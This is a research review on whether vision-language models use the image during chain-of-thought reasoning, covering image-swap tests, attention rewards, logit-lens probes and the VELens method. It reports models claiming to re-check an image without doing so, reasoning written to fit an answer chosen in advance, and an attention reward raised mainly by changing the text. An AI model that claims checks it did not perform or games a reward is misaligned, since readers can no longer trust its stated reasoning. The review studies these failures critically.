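Researchers can find out how early an answer forms by interrupting the reasoning. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the text off after each token, added "Therefore the answer is", and read the probability of the right answer. If ℓₜ is that probability after *t* of *T* tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer, their early-commitment score is

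$$\text{EC-AUC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\bigl(\log \ell_t - \log \ell_t^{\,\text{filler}}\bigr)$$

The second term is the probability of a meaningless filler token, which serves as a baseline. Suppose this probability stays at 0.001 over four tokens of reasoning. If the right answer has a probability of 0.9 from the start, the score is 8.50. If its probability instead climbs from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and finally 0.9, the score is 7.27. The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so the team presumably rescaled them.

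A second measure, the answer-think ratio, divides the total attention on the image during the answer by the total during the reasoning. A third measure is how far the log-probability of the right answer falls when the image is blanked but the text is kept. The table shows all three measures for ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, when the models wrote their own reasoning.

| Model | Early-commitment score | Answer-think ratio | Visual dependence |
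|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.765 | 0.793 | 0.97 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.893 | 0.709 | 0.72 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.238 | 0.661 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.858 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.412 | 0.674 | 0.84 |

In each family, the smaller model committed to an answer earlier, as it did on two other datasets. Sinha and colleagues take this to mean that small models often pick an answer first and then write reasoning to fit it. They consider this one reason step-by-step prompts lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on ChartQA from 83.4% to 79.2%.

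The score can't establish this because it tracks only the correct answer. A model that is certain of a wrong answer from the first token gets a low score, just as an undecided model would. A high score may also mean only that the question was easy. If the model can immediately identify the tallest bar, it is reasonable for it to be certain before it explains why. Detecting commitment itself would require tracking the answer the model eventually gives, whether or not it is correct.

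The answer-think ratio divides the answer tokens' total attention to the image by the reasoning tokens' total, so longer reasoning lowers it even if attention per token stays the same. For example, if each of five answer tokens puts 0.3 of its attention on the image and each reasoning token puts 0.2, the ratio is 0.75 with 10 reasoning tokens and 0.075 with 100. Using averages per token instead of totals would give a ratio of 1.5 in both cases.

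Qwen2.5-VL-3B's visual dependence of 0.06 is also puzzling. With natural logarithms, it means that blanking the chart lowered the probability of the right answer by only about 6%. Yet the model answered 78% of the questions correctly, which it could hardly have done without the chart. The reasoning text had probably already supplied the chart's values.

### Whether the model still needs the image

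Reduced attention to the image is harmless if the model has already stored the relevant visual information. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) describes a short initial window in which the generated tokens attend to the image and store its content in their hidden states. The model then relies increasingly on these hidden states.

Sammani and Deligiannis tested this idea by deleting all visual tokens partway through the reasoning while keeping the hidden information already stored at the text positions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

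| Benchmark and model | Image kept | Deleted after 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath, Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.9 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| LogicVista, Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.6 | 27.9 | 35.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| MMStar, Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.0 | 64.2 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.6 |
| HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 73.8 |

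Early deletion hurt performance most on the mathematics and logic problems (WeMath and LogicVista). Deletion after 200 tokens had little effect on most models. *GeoReason* (2026) cites an earlier study with a similar result, in which removing the image midway lowered accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 43.1% to only 40.9%.

These averages make late deletion look safer than it is, because they include answers that had already ended. On HallusionBench, deletion after 50 tokens removed an average of 53.5% of Qwen3-VL-8B's prompt, but deletion after 200 tokens removed only 1.3%, probably because few answers ran that long. On LogicVista, where many of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers did run that long, deletion after 200 tokens lowered its score by 5.6 points. Qwen3-VL-2B's score fell by only 1.6 points with a similar share of the prompt deleted, so models also differ in how much they depend on the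 image.

*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) reports that when the visual tokens were available only to the early layers, accuracy fell further with written reasoning than with one-token answers. This doesn't contradict the finding that the image matters less later in the reasoning, because the restriction applies from the first word onwards, when the model is still gathering facts.

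Showing models the image again can help. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), inserting the image at four points in the reasoning made attention to it jump each time, and accuracy was about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning. The paper calls visual forgetting the fundamental cause holding back multimodal reasoning, but a gain of that size is limited support for such a strong conclusion.

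Jiang, Guo and colleagues (*ReMAP*, 2026) trained models to request visual information while they reason, either a summary of all the images or a close-up of one region. Switching off these requests in the trained Qwen3-VL-8B lowered its accuracy from 66.5% to 63.9% on V\*, which tests small details, and from 74.2% to 58.7% on MIMIC, a benchmark with several images per question. However, the model starts with a limited number of visual tokens per image and encodes close-ups afresh from the pixels, so the close-ups may provide details it never had as well as restore ones it had stopped using.

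Whether a model should read the image again probably depends on how well words can replace the picture. Jin and colleagues found that written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.1% on mathematics but lowered it by 4.8% on counting objects and 4.6% on locating them. A model can copy the three side lengths of a triangle into its text and work from there, but writing down where forty overlapping objects are is much harder. If the model copies a side length wrongly, it cannot discover the mistake by reasoning further from the text.

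### Claims to have checked the image again

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether models would notice such a mistake if they said they were checking. They made 800 pairs of similar images that give different answers to the same question. The test has four steps:

1. Show the model the first image and let it write its reasoning.
2. Add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again".
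3. Replace the first image with the second.
4. Let the model continue, and mark its answer against the second image.

In another version, the request to check comes from the user as a new message. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Model | Ordinary question | Image swapped, model "checks" | Image swapped, user asks for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
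| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

The Thinking models did much worse after the swap, and larger ones did no better than smaller ones. The models gave the new answer less often as more of the original reasoning was kept. Models write phrases like the inserted sentence on their own in about 90% of their answers, and swapping the image at one of those points gave equally poor or worse results in nearly every case, so the inserted sentence doesn't explain the poor results.

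In ordinary use, the image doesn't change, and a model that relies on its earlier description will usually be right, but checking is meant to catch the cases where that description is wrong. A model's statement that it is checking the image is therefore weak evidence that the image further influenced its answer. The strong results after a user's request show that the models could still read the new image, even with the old reasoning in their context.

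Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of attention. They compared attention to the image over the 100 tokens before and after each request. In one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Thinking model, attention rose from 2.54 to 4.98 when the model announced the check itself, and from 1.80 to 6.49 when the user asked for one. They describe the increase after the model's own announcements as negligible, although attention nearly doubled in this layer.

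In the largest Thinking model, attention to the image was similar after the two kinds of check, at 2.41 and 2.85 in one layer and 1.20 and 1.21 in another. Yet accuracy was 34.1% after one kind of check and 85.4% after the other. The amount of attention on the image can hardly explain this 51-point gap by itself. The user's message may also change how much weight the model gives to its earlier text.

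Doubling the attention weights on the image in every head and layer raised the 8-billion-parameter Thinking model's accuracy after a swap from 36.6% to 54.8%, recovering almost half of what it had lost. This shows that stronger attention to the image can overcome misleading text, but not that weak attention caused the drop in the first place.

### Right region, wrong description

Written reasoning can also be wrong about a region even when the model attends to it. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) recoloured, moved or removed objects in 3,000 pairs of photographs and tested 12 models on them. The models had to compare the two photographs in each pair, so general knowledge about the scene was of little help.

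The team asked whether the two pictures in each pair were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. Some open models contradicted themselves less often on the hard pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rate fell from 19.0% to 11.4%, perhaps because it consistently mistook the hardest pairs for identical pictures.

On pairs with several changes, GLM-4.5V detected a change in 92.5% of cases, but its reasoning scored only 58.3% for faithfulness. Lv and colleagues define that score as agreement between the written reasoning and the visual evidence. Reasoning can match the evidence without having caused the answer, so the score doesn't measure faithfulness in the stricter, causal sense.

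Lv and colleagues then compared attention maps with the text and found two kinds of failure. In some cases, the model hardly attended to the changed region and apparently guessed. In others, it attended to the right region, but the text described the change incorrectly. They interpret the second kind as a made-up explanation that overrides what the model saw. The maps don't establish this, because the visual tokens in that region may not clearly encode the change. If they don't, the text would accurately reflect the model's poor perception.

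### Training on attention

Several teams have rewarded models for attending more to the image, or to the right parts of it, and accuracy usually improved a little. But a model can often raise its attention score without relying more on the evidence.

When a model answered correctly, Jian and colleagues rewarded it based on its attention to the image in the second half of the reasoning divided by its attention in the first half. A model can increase this ratio by attending to the image more later or less earlier. Without the reward, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.1% on MMMU instead of 61.3%. Leaving out an earlier stage of training, on examples that keep returning to the image, lowered the score to 58.8%, so the examples contributed more than the reward did. In *Remember-R1* (2026), a model trained to keep using the image still attended to it less and less as it reasoned, though it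 retained more of its attention than the original model did.

Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, tried to make attention match the text. Their method, SELF-SALIENCY, picks out the sentences in which the model describes the image and uses a separate detector to find the objects they name. The model then receives a reward based on

$$\phi = \frac{\text{average attention on the patches of the named objects}}{\text{highest attention on any patch}}$$

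The attention comes from two heads in layer 22 of Qwen3-VL-8B, which the team chose because their scores correlated best with accuracy. The model trained with the attention reward averaged 64.3% over 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5% after the same training without it. Rewarding attention to the centre of the image, or to objects named in the question, gave no gain. On HallusionBench, however, the model scored 55.7% with the attention reward and 57.1% without it, both below the original Qwen model's 63.2%.

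A model can earn this reward by shifting its attention to the objects it describes or by describing objects it already attends to. To tell these apart, Berger and colleagues gave the same 200 texts to the model before and after training. In the two rewarded heads, the share of image attention on the named objects was 0.462 both times. Averaged over all heads in the layer, it rose from 0.612 to 0.621, a statistically clear but very small increase. Training mainly changed what the model wrote. Its average text shrank from 230 to 150 tokens and referred to larger regions of the image.

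The score can also improve without the objects receiving more attention. Before training, the patch with the most attention was usually in a corner, outside the named objects. If the objects average 0.01 and the corner has 0.10, the score is 0.1. Spreading half of the corner's attention along the edge of the image doubles the score. Berger and colleagues did observe attention shifting from the corners to the edges in the two heads, with a smaller part going towards the centre.

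Once training has rewarded the match between a model's text and its attention, a good match is no longer independent evidence that the reasoning is sound, though text that names the attended regions could still be useful to a reader. The earlier chest X-ray experiments showed a similar problem. Fine-tuning moved MedGemma's attention onto the findings, but its answers remained largely the same without the X-ray.

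Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They trained models to attend to the image throughout the reasoning and to keep the answer's probability low in the first half. They use the resulting changes in attention and early commitment only to confirm that the training took effect. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-drawn objects, the answer-think ratio fell from 0.386 to 0.230 and accuracy rose from 84.2% to 86.5%, but visual dependence rose only from 0.41 to 0.43. Visual dependence rose more in some of the other models.

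For their best evidence, the team took 500 cases that all the models had answered correctly and hid the part of the image each question was about. On CLEVR, this lowered confidence in the original answer by 59.9 points with the new training and by 28.1 points with ordinary fine-tuning on written reasoning. On ChartQA, the drops were 44.2 and 15.6 points. Confidence thus fell more with the new training when the evidence was hidden, but the team didn't hide irrelevant regions for comparison.

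## Probes that test whether the model encoded the evidence

Attention maps and token probabilities don't show what a visual token contains. When a model calls a red traffic light green, they can't show whether it lost the colour or encoded it without using it. Researchers can use probes to read some of a token's content from the hidden states before the model writes anything. Their results suggest that many wrong answers are failures to use encoded evidence, but how many is uncertain because a probe may extract information that the model itself can't use.

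### How the logit lens and linear probes work

The output layer holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. In a normal run, it computes each token's logit as the dot product of that vector with the last hidden state. The logit lens does the same with a hidden state from an earlier layer or another position:

1. Run the model on an image and record the hidden state of one visual token after a chosen layer.
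2. Take the dot product of this hidden state with every token's vector.
3. Turn the results into probabilities with a softmax, or simply rank them.
4. Read off the highest-scoring tokens.

Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has only three words: "lamp" with the vector (1, 1), "green" with (1, 0) and "sky" with (−1, 1). The dot products are 3, 2 and −1, which give probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The lens therefore labels this token "lamp".

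A linear probe needs labelled examples. To find out whether hidden states reveal a red light, a researcher records them for many pictures with and without one, and then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for the hidden states *h* of pictures with a red light and low for the rest. The model itself stays unchanged. If *w* is (1.5, −1) and *b* is −1, the hidden state (2, 1) gives a probability of 0.73. The researcher then tests the probe on new pictures.

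The logit lens needs no training, but it reveals only information that the output layer could turn into a word. A trained probe can detect information in other forms. The probes in this section mostly test for the visual evidence itself, unlike Mann and colleagues' hidden-state probe and the classifiers on first-token logits, which predicted whether an answer was right or a question was answerable.

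### Visual tokens that decode to object names

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied the logit lens to the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In later layers, tokens on a patterned sweater decoded to pieces of "sweater" and "diamond". The team had expected little, because the model was never trained to predict words at those positions. In 170 photographs with one large object, an average of 23.7% of the object's tokens decoded to its name. The figure for Qwen2-VL-2B was 6.5%. Both figures are slightly inflated because the team used the best layer for each image.

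They also tested whether the model needs these tokens by replacing them with an average visual token. Replacing a small object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 tokens, made the model fail on 87% of the open questions it had answered correctly, such as "What is on the bed?" Replacing 40 random tokens changed none of these answers. Blocking the last position of the prompt from attending to the object's tokens hurt performance most in the middle-to-late layers.

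Some of what the lens reveals has no such effect. In one picture of apples, tokens in the background decoded to numbers, possibly a count. Replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in the lens afterwards. Neo and colleagues suspect the numbers are by-products of the language model's processing.

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the lens to compare present and absent objects. Their score, internal confidence, is the highest probability that an object's name reaches at any visual token in any layer. It was higher for objects in the picture than for absent ones. They then tried to erase objects from the visual tokens. If *k* is a visual token's hidden state and *t* a vector for the object's name, the edit is

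$$k' = k - \alpha\,\frac{k \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\,t$$

With *k* = (3, 1), *t* = (2, 0) and α = 1, the result is (0, 1), which has no component in the direction of the name. The team applied the edit only where *k*·*t* was positive.

In LLaVA, the edit removed 86.0% of invented objects from the descriptions but only 6.9% of the real ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the visual tokens encode invented objects more weakly than real ones. The edit shows that this direction affects what the model writes. However, most real objects remained in the descriptions, so the model had other access to them, perhaps because information about them had already reached the text positions before the edit at layer 19.

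When the logit lens fails to find information, that is weak evidence that the information is missing. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares visual tokens with the hidden states of words in about three million image captions, instead of with the output layer's vectors. A token on a building might match "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. Across 15 models, GPT-5 judged 68% of visual tokens interpretable with this method and 24% with the logit lens. A token counted as interpretable if one word out of five fit, even if that word referred to something elsewhere in the image. This criterion was generous, but it was the same for both methods, so the logit lens evidently misses a lot of information.

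### Attention maps, the logit lens and angles

A researcher can also draw a heatmap from the logit lens by colouring each patch according to the probability of a word such as "cat". Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, found that a few very long hidden states, often those of attention sinks, can spoil this map. Their alternative, angular relevance, uses the cosine of the angle between the word's vector *u* and the visual token's hidden state *h*:

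$$R = \frac{u \cdot h}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert}$$

Suppose "cat" has the vector (1, 0), a patch on the cat has the hidden state (3, 1), and a sink patch in the background has the hidden state (10, 30). The sink patch has the higher logit because its dot product with "cat" is 10, compared with 3 for the cat patch. But the cat patch gets the higher relevance because its cosine similarity with "cat" is 0.95, compared with 0.32 for the sink patch.

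Esmaeilkhani and Latecki tested the maps on RefCOCO and its sister datasets, using the segmentation model SAM to turn each map into an outline. The table gives the total overlap between predicted and true outlines as a percentage of the total area they cover together.

| Map | Model | RefCOCO | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.3 | 64.2 |
| Angular relevance | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4 | 69.5 |
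| Attention of selected heads | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.2 | 68.1 |
| Angular relevance | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.1 | 66.4 |

Angular relevance clearly beat the logit lens. The paper also shows examples where the method gives cleaner maps than ordinary attention, but the localization heads that Kang and colleagues selected did about as well.

These maps describe visual tokens after the last layer, where no text position can attend to them. They can show that the model recognised a cat at some point, but the final hidden states they display did not themselves influence the answer.

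### Information that the answers don't reflect

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared vision-language models with their own image encoders on six visual tasks, such as judging depth and finding the same point in two pictures. The full models did much worse and often fell close to guessing. Fu and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **The language model destroys the visual information.** It mostly doesn't, since readouts of the visual tokens at every layer were about as accurate as those of the encoder.
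- **The prompt is unsuitable.** Training a few extra vectors to put in front of the prompt helped only a little.
- **The language model doesn't use the information well.** Fine-tuning the language model improved accuracy more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projection did.

They conclude that the language model is the bottleneck. The third result is weaker than it looks, because the language model usually has far more parameters to adjust. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it has over 95% of the total. The first result may not hold for every task. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information useful for outlining objects builds up over the first two thirds of the language model and then drops steeply.

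Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, looked for the cause of the gap with a readout that needs no training. They marked a shape in one picture and four candidates in another, then checked which candidate's visual tokens were most similar to the marked shape's. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | Shapes | Direct answer | Answer after written reasoning | Similarity of visual tokens |
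|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Familiar, such as stars | 54.1% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Random squiggles | 29.0% | 27.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Familiar, such as stars | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Random squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |

Shahgir and colleagues argue that the models name what they see and then compare the names, which fails for shapes that have no name. Consistent with this, teaching the models arbitrary names for new shapes raised their accuracy. Fine-tuning them on the matching task itself raised it more, even though the shapes were then harder to tell apart with the logit lens than after training on names. A model can therefore use visual information that the lens does not turn into distinct words.

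However, the readout receives the positions of the marked shape and the candidates, while the model has to find them in the pictures. Some of the gap may come from the model failing to locate the shapes rather than failing to compare them.

### Probes on documents

Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, trained linear probes to answer yes/no questions about documents and other images. They trained a separate probe on the hidden states from each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-32B and compared the best one with the model's written answers. The probes in the table use the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. The two columns on the right show results after fine-tuning the language model on the same task.

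| Task | Written answers | Best probe | Written answers, fine-tuned | Best probe, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 68.0% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 96.6% |
| Checking the spelling of a word | 54.4% | 79.8% | 68.1% | 84.4% |
| Parts of a page, such as titles | 66.5% | 92.9% | 83.4% | 92.9% |
| Comparing values in charts | 63.3% | 70.5% | 66.5% | 72.2% |

Kawasaki and colleagues conclude that the model encodes more information than its answers contain. The best layer was often an intermediate one, and fine-tuning only selected groups of layers sometimes narrowed the gap further.

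But each probe was trained on 75,000 to 100,000 examples of the task, while the original model got only an instruction. For colours and shapes, the gap shrank from 25 points to 4 once the model was also trained on the task. The choice of questions probably also widened the original gap, because the team kept only those that a smaller model of the same family had answered wrongly.

The wrong options in the spelling task were that smaller model's misreadings, such as "Spencerlan" for "Spencerian". A probe could therefore also do well without any information from the picture, by learning that made-up words call for "no". Running the same probes without the images would show how much this affects the results.

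Probes on the visual tokens scored close to 50% in most cases, but these tokens may still contain the evidence. They come before the question, so a probe that reads only the visual tokens can't distinguish "Is the background black?" from "Is the background white?", which have opposite answers if the background is black.

### How VELens looks for evidence

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimate what share of a model's errors occur although it encoded the evidence. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in crowded photographs, with a list of options to choose from. People had already marked the objects and labelled their attributes. The team's method, VELens, checks for evidence of the right attribute in five steps:

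1. Take the visual tokens inside the object's box and apply the logit lens to each of them at every layer.
2. For each token, find the best rank of the target word among its spellings, such as "yellow" and "Yellow".
3. Compute the share of competing words, here the other colours, that rank below it.
4. Average this share over the tokens in the box, which gives one number per layer.
5. Give these numbers to a small classifier, trained on the labels, which decides whether the evidence is present.

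If "red" ranks 15th at one token, "yellow" 40th, "blue" 300th, "green" 900th and "white" 2,000th, then "yellow" ranks above three of its four competitors and scores 0.75. Because the score uses ranks, it can detect a colour that has a tiny probability but still ranks above the other colours.

A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. It learns to distinguish the inside of the box from the outside. VELens reports evidence only if both probes are positive. The table gives the AUROC for several kinds of probe, first on LLaVA and then on Qwen.

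| What the probe uses | Colour | Material | Shape | Object | Object and attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word ranks | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.94 / 0.90 |
| Attention | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.78 / 0.78 |
| Jiang and colleagues' internal confidence | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.80 / 0.78 |
| Hidden states (linear probe) | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.86 | – | – |
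| Ranks for the attribute, attention for the object | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.91 |

The best combination takes the object's location from attention and its attribute from word ranks. Attention from the object's name in the question almost always distinguished the object's region from the rest of the picture, but was much less reliable for identifying the object's colour. This fits the example of the dog on the surfboard, where the model attended to the dog but still missed its collar.

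The near-perfect object scores don't show that the models encoded every object. In the training data, the inside of every box was a positive example, even if the encoder had missed the object in it.

### Bounds on the share of unused evidence

VELens found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Veikherman and colleagues count these errors as failures to use encoded evidence and the rest as failures to encode it. Since the probe produces both false positives and false negatives, they also derive bounds from altered images.

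Suppose the probe finds the evidence in 80% of a model's errors. In the same cases, blurring the objects lowers this share to 20%, and highlighting them raises it to 95%. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the model encoded the evidence.

For the lower bound, assume that the probe reports no evidence in at least 80% of the errors where the evidence is truly missing. These errors make up 1 − μ of the total, so they alone account for misses in at least 0.8 × (1 − μ) of all errors. The total is only 0.20:

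$$0.20 \ge 0.80\,(1-\mu) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu \ge 1 - \frac{0.20}{0.80} = 0.75$$

For the upper bound, assume that the probe finds the evidence in at least 95% of the errors where the model did encode it. It found evidence in 80% of all errors:

$$0.80 \ge 0.95\,\mu \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu \le \frac{0.80}{0.95} \approx 0.84$$

The true share then lies between 75% and about 84%. Both steps assume what the paper calls probe dominance. This means that the probe recognises truly missing evidence at least as well as it reports no evidence after the blurring, and detects truly encoded evidence at least as well as it detects evidence after the highlighting.

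In the real experiment, the team weakened the evidence by adding 30% random noise to the object and strengthened it by blurring everything else. The lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. LLaVA's figure implies that the probe missed the evidence in about 69% of its errors after the noise was added. Blurring the background raised detection only from 86.5% to 88.8%, so the upper bound provides little information.

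The lower bound also depends on the amount of noise. With 90% noise, the probe found evidence in only 10.4% of LLaVA's errors, which would put the bound at about 85%. The team chose 30% noise because people could still recognise the object and its attribute at that level. This choice was also more cautious because it made the probe's task easier.

### Where the assumption could fail

The assumption about missing evidence could fail if the probe relies on associations. A visual token that encodes "fire hydrant" may rank "red" highly because hydrants are often red, even if the encoder lost this hydrant's colour. Covering the hydrant with noise removes both the colour and the object that suggests it, so this test would make the probe look more reliable than it is.

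The lower bound could be too high, as the invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the evidence is missing in half of the errors, but associations make the probe report it in 60% of those cases. If the probe detects all the evidence that the model encoded, it finds no evidence in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of errors, as before. After the blurring, it again finds none in 80%. The calculation still gives a lower bound of 75%, although the true share is 50%. Such false detections may be fairly rare among errors, since the same association should push the model towards the right answer.

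The right word can also score highly without ranking first. With 11 colours, a target that always comes second, just behind the model's wrong answer, scores 0.9. The probe may then indicate evidence for "red" even though "orange" ranks higher in the visual tokens. It is debatable whether the model encoded the right colour but failed to use it, or perceived the colour wrongly. Running the probe on the wrong answers as well would show how often they outrank the right ones.

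### Does the probe learn the task itself?

A probe with enough training data might learn to solve a task from raw information in the hidden states, as a separate image classifier would. High accuracy would then reflect the probe's ability rather than the model's. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a check for probes on text models. The check assigns each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the probe on these labels too. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe that reaches 92% on the real task and 60% on the random one has a selectivity of 32 points. One that reaches 95% and 90% has a selectivity of only 5, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence of what the model encoded. A version for images could give every kind of object a random colour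 label.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best solution to one is pure memorisation, which makes it quite unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe's accuracy on a control task fell substantially when it was applied to an untrained model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe, so low selectivity doesn't always mean that the probe learned the task itself instead of extracting information the model had encoded.

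VELens relies on other safeguards. Its attribute classifier receives only one number per layer, so it has little room to learn a task of its own. It also worked on attribute values absent from its training. When trained on all colours but one, for instance, it still recognised the held-out colour better than competing methods did. This is good evidence that the classifier detects something general in the word ranks, but it doesn't rule out associations like the one between hydrants and red.

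### Could the model have used the information?

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the hidden states and see how the answer changes. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the true number of objects from the last position of the prompt, using simple drawings of one to nine objects. Most types of probe exceeded an F1 of 80%, and they were almost perfect for Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers then subtracted the probe's weights for the model's answer from its weights for the true number and added the difference to the hidden state. This raised accuracy on all four sets of drawings over a broad range of strengths, whereas adding random directions lowered it.

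The model can therefore use this direction when it writes a number. But the researchers supplied the right answer by choosing which number to push towards, so the gain doesn't show that the model had the right count in the original run. Pushing towards a wrong number might have worked just as well. All objects in the drawings also had the same size and stood on a white background, so a probe could have estimated their number from the area they covered. The team also tested the probes on real photographs, where covered area is a less useful clue.

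A more practical experiment used a probe to predict when the model's count was wrong. Asking the model again only when the probe predicted an error raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points. The probe is useful here whether it detects a count encoded in the model or only recognises difficult pictures.

Veikherman and colleagues increased the model's attention to the object's box without supplying the answer. In all heads and layers, they multiplied the attention weights from every text token to the box by about 7.4, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had found evidence and 12% of the other errors. It also made 4.74% of the originally correct answers wrong.

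The difference supports the diagnosis, since stronger attention to the object should help more if its tokens contain the answer. But the model may have been closer to the right answer on the errors with detected evidence, so that any disturbance could have corrected them. Boosting attention to another part of the picture would test this. About three quarters of these errors also remained. Correcting them may have required a different intervention, or the information may have been in a form that the model couldn't use.

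The layer at which visual evidence becomes available could also matter, because text positions can use it only if enough layers remain to process it. In Qwen, evidence of colour became much easier to read near the last layers. It may have become available too late to affect the answer, or it may have been present earlier in a form that the logit lens does not detect.

VELens gives stronger evidence that visual tokens contain information related to the right answer than that the model could have used it. Recolouring the object would separate the colour from its associations. If a hydrant is changed from red to blue and the probe's output changes to match while the model's answer stays the same, the model encoded the change. Copying internal values between the two runs, as *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* suggests for attention heads, would show whether the answer can depend on the encoded colour.
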